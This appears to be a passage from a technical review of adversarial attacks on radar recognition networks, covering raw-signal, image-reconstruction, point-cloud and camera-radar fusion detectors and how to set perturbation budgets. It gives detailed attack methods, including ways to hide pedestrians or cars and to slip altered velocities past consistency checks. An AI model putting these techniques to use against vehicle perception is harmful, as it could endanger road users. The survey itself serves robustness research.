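Some radar networks recognise aircraft or other targets from a high-resolution range profile, which gives the echo strength at each distance along the target. A profile contains only magnitudes, but unlike a spectrogram it has no overlapping windows, so an attacker who has altered one can choose any phases and invert the transform. Every altered profile with non-negative values therefore has a matching set of complex samples, unless the software padded the data first. Huang, Chen and colleagues published adversarial attacks on range-profile recognition in 2020. Du,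 Cong and colleagues published an attack in 2022 that takes account of which locations in a profile are most vulnerable.

*Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, by Guesmi and Alouani, concerns an ultra-wideband radar, which sends pulses lasting a few nanoseconds. They recorded echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus, with 660 samples per echo. They fed these samples directly to a small convolutional network, which classified 99.3% of 294 test echoes correctly.

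When each echo had its own perturbation, FGSM succeeded on 93% of echoes at an ε of 0.002, and PGD on 87%. PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM, so Guesmi and Alouani probably used too few steps or the wrong step size. Universal perturbations needed to be 10 to 25 times larger for similar success rates. At an ε of 0.05, they reached 90% to 92%.

These rates apply when the perturbation lines up exactly with the echo. When Guesmi and Alouani shifted it by a random amount, the success rate of PGD at an ε of 0.002 fell from 87% to 1%, and the universal perturbation at an ε of 0.05 became 36% less effective. The radar's sampling rate may explain much of this loss. The radar operates between 3 and 4 GHz and takes 7.69 billion samples per second, so a wave in the middle of its band completes a cycle in about 2.2 samples. A shift of one sample turns the phase by about 164 degrees, which almost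 reverses the perturbation.

Guesmi and Alouani therefore moved the universal perturbation to a random position before taking the gradient at each step of its computation, which favours patterns that work at any position. At an ε of 0.05, this raised the success rate on shifted data by 30%. A filter that kept only the range of frequencies holding 95% of the echoes' power made the attack 20% less effective. To counter this, they applied the same filter to the perturbation during the optimisation, then clipped the result to ε. Clipping can restore some of the frequencies the filter removed, so the perturbation stays only approximately within the filter's range. With both changes, the attack succeeded on 84% of filtered echoes at an ε of 0.05.

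The final version, a-RNA, also limits the perturbation to a short stretch of the signal, though shorter perturbations were less effective. With 600 samples and an ε of 0.02, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 17% for random noise of the same magnitude. Adversarial training helped against small perturbations but not large ones, which is unsurprising because the training examples had an ε of only 0.002.

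*Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar attack for time series in general. Its perturbation is also universal, works at any position in time, and consists mainly of frequencies present in the original data. Attacks on many kinds of raw signals seem to face the same problems of timing and frequency, which rarely arise when an attacker edits a finished map.

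### Perturbations of complex baseband sequences

A cognitive radar adapts to its surroundings, so it must recognise any interference it receives. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated networks that identify ten types of deliberate interference. The networks take sequences of 2,000 complex samples from which the receiver has removed the carrier frequency. Xing and colleagues trained nine networks, including convolutional and recurrent networks and transformers, and all were at least 98% accurate on the 1,000 test sequences. The attacks were untargeted and could change each value by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

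Their attack cuts the sequence into three segments at random points. It shifts each segment slightly in time, then either adds noise to it or rotates its phase. The attack averages the gradient over ten such random versions before each of its 20 steps. This prevents the perturbation from relying on the exact position or phase of a feature in the source network.

| Attack | White-box success | Average transfer success |
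|---|---|---|
| FGSM with accumulated gradients | 93% | 44% |
| The same, with random time shifts only | 86% | 52% |
| The full method | 85% | 67% |

The method has a somewhat lower white-box success rate but transfers much better. The best competing attack transferred in 56.65% of cases. A gradient-smoothing attack designed for images reached only 30%, compared with 40% for plain FGSM. Smoothing suits photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but it can erase the fast phase changes that carry information in a radar signal. Transfer was hardest from recurrent networks to transformers, at 43%.

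Random shifts weakened the attacks far less here than in the ultra-wideband experiment. Xing and colleagues' attack kept a 100% success rate for shifts of up to 30 samples on examples they had first screened, while the rates of competing attacks fell as low as about 72%. Removing the carrier probably helps all of these attacks, because the remaining signal changes more slowly from sample to sample.

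Xing and colleagues also simulated passing one altered sequence through a matched filter, which compares the received signal with the radar's own waveform and strengthens whatever resembles it, much as the Fourier transforms strengthen a tone. The perturbation resembles noise, so it gains little. The noise floor rose by 5.812 dB, while the highest peak didn't change, to the nearest thousandth of a decibel. Any added perturbation would normally change the peak's height slightly, so Xing and colleagues may have scaled both outputs to the same peak before comparing them.

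The rise in the noise floor, which they call minor, amounts to nearly four times the noise power. A CFAR detector would raise its threshold along with the noise and could miss weaker echoes. Contrary to their claim, the permitted change of 0.05 is also too large to hide in the rounding of the samples, since it is about 100 levels with 12-bit samples.

The form of a raw-sample perturbation depends on the network's input. When the network takes the map as input, coherent tones help the attacker because the transforms amplify them. A network that takes the samples directly can be misled by a perturbation that looks like noise, even though later processing would suppress most of the change.

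### Gradients through image reconstruction

A millimetre-wave imaging system measures echoes from many positions and combines them into a detailed picture. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, asked whether changes to the measurements could produce a picture of the attacker's choice. They made the whole reconstruction differentiable and optimised a list w with one complex number for each measuring position:

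minimise over w: ‖reconstructed image − chosen image‖₂² + λ‖w‖₂²

The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the perturbation small. The attack was simulated on ten reconstruction algorithms, five classical and five learned.

Dorje and colleagues let the perturbation have a tenth of the power of the radar's signal, or about a third of its amplitude, whereas many attacks in this field allow only very small changes. They measured success by the structural similarity between the reconstructed image and the chosen one, where 1 means the images are identical. When the chosen image showed a different object, the average similarity was 0.87 for the classical algorithms and 0.69 for the learned ones. When the chosen image was blank, the averages were 0.74 and 0.17.

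Back-projection, the simplest of the classical algorithms, multiplies the measurements by a fixed matrix, so the picture changes in proportion to any change in the measurements. Because the algorithm correctly reconstructs the data it receives, the classical results don't show the kind of weakness that adversarial examples reveal in a network. A learned algorithm is trained on many pictures and may make an unusual input look more like a familiar one, which would make a blank image especially hard to produce.

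Dorje and colleagues conclude that learned algorithms are more robust, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Three of the five learned algorithms worked only on simulated measurements, so they can't have received the same recorded data as the classical ones. The smallest suitable perturbation is also harder to find for a learned algorithm. Linear algebra gives it directly for back-projection, but gradient descent through a deep network may stop at a larger one.

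## Automotive radar point clouds and object detectors

Developers of driving software often can't choose which stage of the radar's processing their networks read, because most imaging radars, the newer high-resolution type, output only a point cloud, according to Alsharif and colleagues. Each point usually has a distance, a direction, a radar cross-section and a radial velocity relative to the car carrying the radar. An attacker who edits the point cloud has far fewer numbers to change than in a range-Doppler map, and those numbers have to be consistent with one another.

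Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, describe what seems to be the only gradient-based attack designed for radar point clouds. They built a classifier called R-PointNet, which adds radar-specific features to PointNet, a network for 3D shapes, and reads points collected over a few frames. They then attacked it with R-C&W, a radar version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On recorded radar measurements, they found that an "indistinguishable" perturbation could dramatically degrade classification.

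The paper's abstract gives no accuracy before or after the attack, and it omits the classes, the number of recordings and the number of frames in each cloud. It also omits which attributes R-C&W alters and how the attack measures the distance between the original and altered points, so "indistinguishable" could mean a shift of one centimetre or of half a metre. The claim is plausible given how PointNet works, but the abstract gives no figure to compare with the success rates for gestures or spectrograms.

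### How PointNet pools points

PointNet has to give the same answer whatever order the points come in. It runs the same small network on every point separately, which produces a list of features for each, and then keeps only the largest value of each feature:

uₖ = max over i of hₖ(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th point with all its attributes, hₖ(pᵢ) is the k-th feature computed from it, and the values uₖ together summarise the cloud. Another network converts this summary into class scores. PointNet++, the successor to PointNet, first groups neighbouring points and pools within each group, so it also captures local shape.

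Suppose a cloud has three points and the small network computes three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Point B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Point C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Summary | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Point C contributes nothing to the summary, so the network would give the same answer without it, and the gradient with respect to C is zero. Points A and B are critical points. Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, link PointNet's tolerance of missing points and random shifts to its reliance on critical points. This reliance also helps an attacker, who can use the gradient to find the points that matter. Tan and Kotthaus (2023), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, often fooled popular networks by shifting a single point.

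Radar point clouds probably benefit less from this tolerance. PointNet usually summarizes a cloud in 1,024 features. If a radar detects 20 points on a car, each point supplies about 51 of those features on average, so it is likely that few of the points are redundant.

Pooling also limits what each kind of edit can do. Adding a point can only raise the summary's values. For example, a new point whose third feature is 0.8 raises the summary's third value from 0.4 to 0.8. Deleting a point can only lower the values, so removing A reduces the first value from 0.9 to 0.5. Moving a point, or changing its velocity or cross-section, can raise values as well as lower them.

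Positions, velocities and cross-sections are continuous, so an attacker can follow their gradients directly, but adding or deleting a point is all-or-nothing. To add a point, an attacker can copy a critical point, which leaves the summary unchanged, and then use gradients to move the copy. Xiang, Qi and Li's *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) introduced attacks on PointNet that move existing points or add new ones, either scattered or in small clusters. To delete points, an attacker can try removing each one, keep the deletion that lowers the correct class's score most, and repeat. With 20 points, the first round takes only 20 runs of the network. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes similar deletion attacks on lidar data.

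### Measuring distance between point clouds

The original Carlini-Wagner attack penalises the squared L2 norm of the perturbation, which works for a grid because each cell has a fixed place. The points in a cloud have no fixed order, so swapping two rows of the list can make the L2 norm large although the cloud is the same.

Tsai and colleagues attacked PointNet++ on computer-designed shapes and replaced the L2 penalty with two others:

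minimise over δ: f(x′) + α · D_C(x′, x) + β · D_K(x′)

The term f plays the same role as in the original attack. D_C is the Chamfer distance, the average squared distance from each altered point to its nearest original point. D_K penalises altered points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, since a defender could easily remove them. The constants α and β weight the penalties, and a separate limit caps how far any point may move.

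Two features of this objective would cause problems on radar data. First, the Chamfer distance is measured only from the altered cloud to the original. Deleting half the points therefore doesn't increase the distance, because every remaining point still coincides with an original one. This didn't matter for Tsai and colleagues, who only moved points, but a radar attack that may delete points needs a distance measured in both directions. Second, D_K may be a poor measure of what looks natural, because radar points on a single car can be far apart and their pattern changes from frame to frame even when nothing moves.

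The larger problem is that both penalties measure only positions. If R-C&W also changes velocities or cross-sections, its distance must weigh metres against metres per second and decibels. Those weights partly determine which attribute the attack alters, because the optimisation favours the change that helps the attack most per unit of distance. Without knowing the weights, we can't tell from the success of R-C&W whether position or velocity is the weaker point.

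### Which attributes radar networks rely on

Researchers have tested the importance of velocity and cross-section more thoroughly in studies without an attacker. In *Human Identification Using an Automotive Radar*, van Schothorst - Allemekinders (2023) used a design much like R-PointNet to identify people from points collected over several frames. The thesis examines the effect of adding velocity, cross-section and a time label for each point to the input. For object detection, Alsharif and colleagues cite earlier work on the View-of-Delft data set showing that both velocity and cross-section can improve a PointPillars network.

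The most direct evidence comes from Cennamo's (2022) University of Wuppertal thesis, *Radar-based Environment Perception for Automotive Applications*. Cennamo compared how well PointNet++, PointNet and simpler methods, including a random forest (which combines many decision trees), identified the points in a cloud that came from pedestrians. To find out what each method relied on, he added increasingly strong noise to the velocity, position or radar cross-section in the test data, one attribute at a time.

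Velocity was the most informative attribute and strongly affected precision, the share of reported pedestrian points that belonged to pedestrians. Position, which only PointNet++ used, mattered more for recall, the share of real pedestrian points that the network found. Cennamo, Kaestner and Kummert's *Towards Pedestrian Detection in Radar Point Clouds with PointNets* (2021), which covers the same study, adds that context is also important.

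These results suggest that an attacker who wants to create false pedestrians should alter velocities first, while one who wants to hide real pedestrians may also need to alter positions. False pedestrians can also appear without an attacker. RadarPCNN, another of Cennamo's networks, labelled points from roadside bushes as pedestrians, possibly because leaves moving in the wind gave those points velocities like a walker's.

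But a noise test measures how much a network relies on an input, not how vulnerable it is to small changes in that input. If someone walks towards the radar at 1.4 metres per second, an attacker can make that person look stationary by setting the velocities to zero. With velocity cells of 0.1 metres per second, this changes the person's main velocity by 14 cells, and any network that uses velocity sensibly should respond. If a change of one or two cells had the same effect, the network would have an adversarial weakness, which Cennamo's tests with random noise can't rule out.

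In *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*, Ciprián-Sánchez (2025) found that most architectures for coloured point clouds could be misled by much smaller changes to colour than to position. This is a hint that radar networks may be similarly sensitive to changes in velocity and cross-section, which, like colour, are attributes attached to a position. The analogy is loose, though, because almost any colour can occur at any position, whereas velocities on a moving object follow a pattern.

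### The kinematic constraint

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second along the axis of a stationary radar. All parts of its body move at the same speed, but the radar measures only the part of the velocity that lies along its line of sight. A point at angle β from the axis therefore has a radial velocity of 10 · cos β. At a distance of 10 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide can span directions from 0 to 10 degrees:

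| Direction | Correct velocity (m/s) | One point altered | All points altered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 5° | 9.96 | 9.96 | 7.97 |
| 10° | 9.85 | 8.00 | 7.88 |

An attacker who changes the last point's velocity to 8 metres per second puts it 1.85 metres per second from the correct value. This is about 18 cells of 0.1 metres per second, far more than an ordinary measurement error. Even a 5-degree error in the point's measured direction would change the expected velocity by only about two cells.

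More generally, the velocities of points on a rigid object follow

vᵢ = a · cos βᵢ + b · sin βᵢ

where a and b are the same for every point. This holds even when the car is turning, because the rotation adds no further term to the radial velocities. A defender can find the a and b that best fit an object's points and check how far each point lies from the curve. An attacker who wants to pass this check can no longer choose 20 velocities for 20 points, only a and b. R-C&W could include such a limit by fitting the curve after each step and moving the velocities back onto it. The abstract doesn't mention whether it does.

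The values in the last column of the table pass the check, but they can still conflict with the object's movement between frames. If frames arrive every 50 milliseconds, the car moves 50 centimetres from one to the next, while a velocity of 8 metres per second implies only 40. This 10-centimetre gap is smaller than the 15-centimetre range cell of a radar with a bandwidth of 1 GHz, but by the fifth frame it has grown to 40 centimetres. R-PointNet reads several frames together, so its input may contain enough information to reveal the mismatch, but the network has not necessarily learned to use it.

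Such a check also needs exceptions. The top of a rolling wheel moves at twice the car's speed and the bottom is momentarily at rest, so a few points on a car driving at 10 metres per second can have velocities anywhere between 0 and 20 metres per second. An attacker could hide an altered velocity near a wheel. The check is weakest for pedestrians, the class for which Cennamo found velocity most informative, because their swinging arms and legs make a wide spread of velocities normal.

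Deleting points doesn't break the pattern, since the remaining points still lie on the curve. Radars also miss points naturally when an echo falls below the detection threshold. An added point must fit the curve and have a plausible position and strength. If the list stores received strength instead of cross-section, moving a point should also change its strength, because received power falls with the fourth power of distance. A point moved from 10 to 11 metres should become 1.7 dB weaker.

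### How attacking a detector differs

An object detector has to find the objects in a point cloud itself, whereas a classifier like R-PointNet returns one label for points that an earlier step has already assigned to one object. *TileMask* (Zhu et al.) describes the usual detection procedure for radar, in which the network outputs many candidates, each with a location and a confidence score for every class. Software then discards candidates that score below a threshold and merges the rest into the final detections.

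An attacker can therefore try to hide an object, create a false one, move a box or change its class. Hiding an object is harder than it looks. Suppose a network produces three candidates for the same car, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45, and the threshold is 0.5. Before the attack, the software merges the first two into one detection. If the attacker lowers only the highest score, from 0.9 to 0.4, the second candidate survives and the car is still detected. The attack has to lower every candidate that could represent the car, for example by minimising

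Σⱼ max(0, sⱼ − τ)

where sⱼ is the score of candidate j, τ is the threshold, and the sum covers all candidates near the car. To create a false object, the attacker needs to raise only one candidate above the threshold. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a less specific goal against lidar detectors, which is to disrupt detection without choosing an object or a place.

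The design of the detector also affects the gradient. In PointPillars, the features change smoothly while a point moves within a vertical column, but they jump when it crosses into the next, and the gradient does not capture this jump. In Cennamo's two-stage radar detector, the first stage selects points as proposed object centres and moves them closer to the true centre, and the second stage estimates a box for each proposal. Shifting or deleting a proposed centre might therefore do more damage than making the same change to another point.

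An attack's success is harder to define for a detector. Researchers usually report mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds and averages the result over the classes. A fall in this measure can come from missed cars, false detections or badly placed boxes, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could hide a chosen car. Hiding a car in one frame may also achieve little if the vehicle's tracking software retains the car's track from the previous frame.

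### Altered radar points in camera-radar detectors

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered the radar points given to RADIANT and CRN, two detectors that combine radar with camera images. They used nuScenes, a large public set of driving recordings, and left the images unchanged. They introduced errors in the points' distances, removed points, or added false "ghost" points. They didn't use gradients or alter velocities. The table gives the mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

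| Change to the radar points | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| Distance error of 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |
| 70% of points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| Ghost points added, 10% of the original number | 0.386 | 0.582 |
| Ghost points added, 50% of the original number | 0.372 | 0.537 |

The scores drop only slightly even when the changes are large. An error of 200% could place a point at 60 metres instead of 20, yet it lowers CRN's score by only 8% and RADIANT's by 4%. A few ghost points even raise both scores slightly, so differences of less than 0.01 probably mean little. False points lowered CRN's score more than missing ones did, perhaps because only the false points contradict the camera's evidence.

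Zhou and colleagues attribute the small drops to the detectors' dependence on the camera. Such detectors commonly propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They also give less weight to points with low confidence. Blurring the images supports this explanation, since strong vertical motion blur lowered the precision of both detectors by about a quarter. (The two sets of tests don't start from the same scores. Without an attack, CRN scored 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests, so only the relative drops are comparable.)

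Networks that estimate the distance of everything in the image use radar distances more directly, and they were more sensitive to errors in those distances. A 200% error in the radar distances raised the average error of three such networks by 13% to 21%.

The experiment shows that these detectors tolerate crude errors in the radar data. It doesn't measure the worst case, because an attacker with access to gradients could place ghost points where the filter would accept them. It also provides little evidence about radar-only detectors, which have no camera image to compensate for radar errors.

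### Detectors that read dense maps

Evidence is scarcest for detectors that read maps or larger blocks of radar data. RODNet reads range-azimuth maps, RADDet reads blocks of range, azimuth and velocity data, and several networks trained on K-Radar also use elevation. No one seems to have published a gradient-based attack that freely edits the stored input of any of these networks, so there are no success rates, perturbation sizes or transfer rates to report.

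The closest work on this topic is *TileMask* (2023), in which Zhu and colleagues wrote that there had been no studies of adversarial attacks on radar object detection networks. That was fair for detectors but not for road radar in general, because *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* had attacked a network that recognises road users in 2022. That network classifies one echo at a time and doesn't have to locate anything.

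Zhu and colleagues ran both digital and physical experiments. Their attack starts from a model of the target vehicle as a large number of small reflecting surfaces. The mixed signal at antenna k is the sum of their echoes:

s(t, k) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · exp(−j2π(2S·dᵢ·t/c + k·d·cos(aᵢ)/λ))

Here j is the imaginary unit, t is time, S is the chirp slope and d is the antenna spacing. Surface i has an echo amplitude Pᵢ, a distance dᵢ and an angle of arrival aᵢ, measured from the line of antennas. The detector's input is the range-azimuth map computed from this sum.

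The attack changes the amplitudes Pᵢ by covering parts of the vehicle with small metal tiles. The amplitude from a tile is proportional to exp(−φ²/2σ²), where φ is the angle between the tile's strongest reflection and the direction to the radar, and σ depends on the material. An optimisation alternates between choosing the tilt of each tile and choosing the number, positions and sizes of the objects that carry the tiles, because the number of objects must be an integer.

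The resulting change to the map is far more restricted than an FGSM or PGD perturbation because the tiles can alter only the echoes from the covered parts of the vehicle. The detector usually reads several consecutive maps, so the same tiles also have to work as the distance changes. The 93% success rate that Zhu and colleagues highlight comes from physical objects on a vehicle, and their summary gives no separate rate for the digital experiments. A digital attack without these restrictions should need smaller changes to the map, but *TileMask* doesn't measure how much smaller.

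Attacks on the newest detectors would face a different restriction. The RADE-Net detector by Leitgeb and colleagues takes two projections of a K-Radar frame as input, one keeping the maximum over velocity and the other the maximum over elevation. At any given range and azimuth, the highest value in each projection must be the same, because both come from the strongest cell at that position in the original frame. An attacker who edits the projections separately can make these values differ, and comparing them would reveal the change, provided that later scaling keeps them comparable.

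Editing the full block before the projection avoids this problem but makes the gradient sparse because, as in PointNet's pooling, only the cell with the largest value along each projected line receives any gradient. An attacker can raise a projected value by changing one cell, but lowering it requires reducing every cell along that line that exceeds the new value. RADE-Net predicts object centres and box dimensions with separate parts of the network, so an attack could distort a car's box without moving its centre.

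## How to define a perturbation budget for radar data

The experiments described so far limit the attacker in very different ways. The table lists the limits from one main paper for each kind of input.

| Experiment | Data changed | Scaling | Norm and size | Validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozbulak and colleagues | Range-Doppler frames | 0 to 1; linear or decibels not stated | No ε stated for BIM; median L2 and L∞ reported afterwards | Values from 0.31 to 0.83; 256 grey levels; one second of computing |
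| Czerkawski and colleagues | Complex spectrograms; for the other networks, either these or cadence-velocity diagrams, not stated which | Not stated | L∞ of 0.1 | None stated |
| Xie and colleagues | Heatmaps and voxel counts | Voxels: number of points; heatmaps: not given in the abstract | Weighted distance, no cap; size not given in the abstract | Whole-number voxel counts |
| Valtl and Issakov | Raw samples | Not given in the abstract | Universal patch; size not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract |
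| Hadad and colleagues | Point clouds | Not given in the abstract | "Indistinguishable"; norm and size not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract |

The spectrogram experiment has the clearest limit, 0.1, but its physical size depends on how the data were scaled. An attacker who uses the full limit changes both the real and the imaginary part of a cell by 0.1, so the perturbation has a power of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If Czerkawski and colleagues scaled each channel to a variance of 1, the average signal power is 2 and the perturbation is 20 dB weaker than the signal. If they instead divided by the largest magnitude, and the average power was 30 dB below that peak, the perturbation is 13 dB stronger than the signal. Misclassifying every recording would be a serious weakness in the classifier if the perturbation were the weaker one, but it would be unsurprising if the perturbation were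 stronger than the signal.

The permitted range for the gesture frames suggests that their scale is probably logarithmic or includes an offset. If the values were proportional to amplitude, the strongest cell in the whole data set (0.83) would be only 8.6 dB above the weakest (0.31), and receiver noise alone usually varies more than that across a map. On a logarithmic scale that spans 60 dB from 0 to 1, one grey level would be about a quarter of a decibel. Ozbulak and colleagues give the BIM step as both 0.0015 and half a grey level, but half a grey level is 0.0020.

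### Why the image convention fails

Many attacks on photographs allow each colour value to change by up to 8/255. This convention works because anyone can see that the altered photograph still shows a cat, whereas few people can tell by looking whether a range-Doppler map still shows a left swipe. Ozbulak and colleagues add that a small change to a radar frame can make it invalid as data, which rarely happens with a photograph. Whether a change is visible also depends on the display's colour scale.

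The size of the change that ε allows depends on how the data are scaled. The table compares three ways of scaling a map with a peak of 0 dB and a noise floor at −60 dB to values between 0 and 1. For each, it shows how far an attacker with an ε of 8/255 can raise a cell at the noise floor and lower the cell at the peak.

| Scaling | Noise cell, from −60 dB | Peak cell, from 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in amplitude | Up to −30 dB | Down to −0.3 dB |
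| Linear in power | Up to −15 dB | Down to −0.1 dB |
| Logarithmic, spanning 60 dB | Up to −58.1 dB | Down to −1.9 dB |

On the amplitude scale, an ε of 8/255 is 0.031, which is 30 dB below the peak and 30 dB above the noise floor, so the attacker can make any empty cell look like a clear echo. On the logarithmic scale, the same ε is 8/255 of 60 dB, or 1.9 dB. Inventing a weak object is harder there than on a linear scale, because 1.9 dB is small compared with the noise, whose level varies from cell to cell with a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB before averaging. But the attacker can weaken a strong echo much more than on either linear scale.

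### Norms on the normalised array

The simplest budget limits a norm of the change to the network's input:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε or ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Standard attacks and defences use these limits, so running the same tests on a radar network as on any other network takes almost no new code. The limits also apply directly to the network's input values, which makes them suitable for testing the network itself.

The L2 norm depends on the number of cells as well as the scaling. Stretching a spectrogram from 64 rows to 128 makes the L2 norm of the same physical change about 1.4 times as large. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of cells removes this effect, but no similar correction exists for an unknown scaling.

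An L∞ limit on a logarithmic map limits the factor by which each cell's amplitude can change. A limit of 1.9 dB allows factors between 0.80 and 1.24, whether the cell contains noise or a reflection from a car.

### Energy relative to the signal

A ratio of energies avoids the arbitrary unit. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, use one to test networks that recognise people and their activities from the way bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. They define the perturbation-to-signal ratio as

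10 · log₁₀(‖δ‖₂² / ‖x‖₂²)

and set the L2 limit for each recording to ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−S/20), where S is the chosen signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels. They tested activity recognition on laboratory recordings and on recordings from homes and offices. The success rates in the table are averages over five networks, with and without the physical constraints described below.

| Ratio S | Limit as a share of the signal's L2 norm | Success, laboratory | Success, homes and offices |
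|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| 10 dB | 32% | 58.9% | 59.2% |
| 5 dB | 56% | 64.8% | 69.4% |

Multiplying all the data by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. If the Fourier transforms preserve energy, the ratio is the same in the raw samples and in the complex range-Doppler map, so it can be used to compare attacks at different stages of processing.

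However, the ratio doesn't limit where the attacker puts the energy. Suppose a map has 32,768 cells, with one echo of amplitude 1 and noise of amplitude 0.001 in every other cell. At a ratio of 20 dB, an attacker can put all the permitted energy into one cell and create a false echo of amplitude 0.1, which is 40 dB above the noise. If a wall with an echo of amplitude 10 comes into view, the permitted false echo rises to amplitude 1, as strong as the original echo.

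The ratio also loses its meaning if computed after the wrong normalisation. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes first subtract the mean from their data and divide by the standard deviation. If an amplitude has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, a ratio of 20 dB after this step corresponds to 40 dB in the original units. Decibel values are also unsuitable for computing the ratio, because adding a constant to all of them changes the ratio without changing the measurement.

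### Limits relative to the noise floor or detection threshold

A radar's own noise offers a natural unit. With σ as the typical noise amplitude in a cell, the limit could be

|δᵢ| ≤ k · σ for every cell i

With k = 1, the perturbation changes no cell by more than receiver noise might. Two recordings of the same scene would differ by about as much, so there is little doubt about the correct label. This is the closest radar equivalent to an invisible change in a photograph.

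A limit on each cell still lets all cells change together. If typical noise cells all double in amplitude, the noise power rises by 6 dB across the map, which is easy to notice. The budget's unit also has to match the stage of processing, because a tone that is below the noise in the raw samples can be far above it in the map after the transforms.

A second version uses the detection threshold. If a detector reports a cell when its power exceeds T times the noise power, the rule for every cell that was originally below the threshold is

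|xᵢ + δᵢ|² < T · σ²

If a perturbation budget requires every cell below the detector's threshold to stay below it, the attacker can't create a detection. Requiring the other cells to stay above the threshold prevents the attacker from removing one. Together, these conditions protect the point cloud but not necessarily a network that reads the whole map, because thousands of cells can change in a coordinated way below the threshold. The budget also changes with the detector's settings.

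Xing and colleagues measured two effects of a perturbation after the matched filter. With y as the filter's original output and y′ as its output after the attack, these are

peak attenuation = 10 · log₁₀(max|y|² / max|y′|²)

noise-floor lift = 10 · log₁₀(Σ|y′|² / Σ|y|²)

where the sums cover the cells away from the main peak. They justify their L∞ limit on the raw samples by the transmitter's dynamic range and by the need to avoid alarms in the receiver. But an L∞ limit doesn't determine how far the noise floor rises after the filter, so a budget for this purpose should limit the lift directly.

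Neither the average noise level nor the highest peak reliably reveals a single false object. If one of 2,000 noise cells is raised to 15 dB above the noise, the average rises by less than 0.1 dB, and the highest peak doesn't change if the real target is stronger. A budget that limits the average therefore also needs a limit on individual cells.

### Separate limits for each point attribute

In a point cloud, any single distance has to add metres to metres per second and decibels. One solution is to divide each change by the radar's measurement error for that attribute:

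|Δr| ≤ k · σᵣ, |Δv| ≤ k · σᵥ, |Δs| ≤ k · σₛ

Here r is the distance, v the radial velocity and s the radar cross-section in decibels, each with its own measurement error σ. Direction needs a fourth limit of the same form. With these limits, using centimetres instead of metres gives an attacker no advantage.

Separate limits also show which attribute is easiest to attack. Ciprián-Sánchez found that colours are easier to attack than positions. A single pooled limit would have hidden this, because an attack would have used most of the limit on colour. For radar, an experimenter could allow changes to velocity alone, then to cross-section alone, and compare the results.

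Resolution is a convenient unit for the budget because it follows from the chirp settings, but it differs from measurement error. Resolution is how far apart two objects must be for the radar to separate them. The radar can often locate a single strong echo to a fraction of a cell by interpolating between neighbouring cells, so a limit of one resolution cell may be several times the ordinary error. For a weak echo, the two may be similar.

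Limits on individual points also allow coordinated changes that measurement error would rarely produce. If a car has 20 points with independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the average error has a standard deviation of σ/√20, or about 0.22σ. An attacker who shifts all 20 points by σ in the same direction stays within the limit for every point but moves the average by about 4.5 standard deviations. Independent errors would almost never cause such a shift, though a calibration error common to all the points could.

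### Counts of added and deleted points

Adding or deleting a point isn't a small change to any attribute, so it needs a separate budget:

n₊ + n₋ ≤ m

where n₊ is the number of added points, n₋ the number of deleted ones and m the limit. Some attacks on other kinds of point cloud already keep the number of altered points low. *Less Is More* (2025) reports a 100% success rate with minimal modifications, and Shi (2025), in *RDPA*, reports leading success rates after altering only 3.5% of the points.

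Limiting the number of altered points suits radar because detections near the threshold appear and disappear between frames even without an attack. If a parked car produces between 16 and 20 points in successive frames, deleting two is within the ordinary variation. Percentage limits taken from other sensors work poorly for radar. A 3.5% limit allows about 36 altered points in a cloud of 1,024, but only 0.7 on a car with 20 radar points, so the attacker couldn't alter even one.

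The count leaves out what the points do. A false point in a roadside bush costs as much as one in the middle of the lane, and a weak point costs as much as a strong one. An added point therefore also needs limits on its position, velocity and strength. (Visibility is no help here either. Lou (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, notes that people usually notice altered points more easily than altered pixels, because a point cloud has no colours to conceal the change. That applies to dense scans of recognisable shapes, and a handful of radar points rarely has one.)

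### Restriction to possible data

All the rules so far limit the size of a change. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, add conditions that the altered data must meet:

minimise over δ: ½‖δ‖₂² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and a wrong output

Each component of g measures one property of the data, and b contains the permitted values. Examples include the debt-to-income ratio in a loan application and relations between sensor readings in an industrial plant. An attack counts as successful only if the output is wrong and every property has a permitted value.

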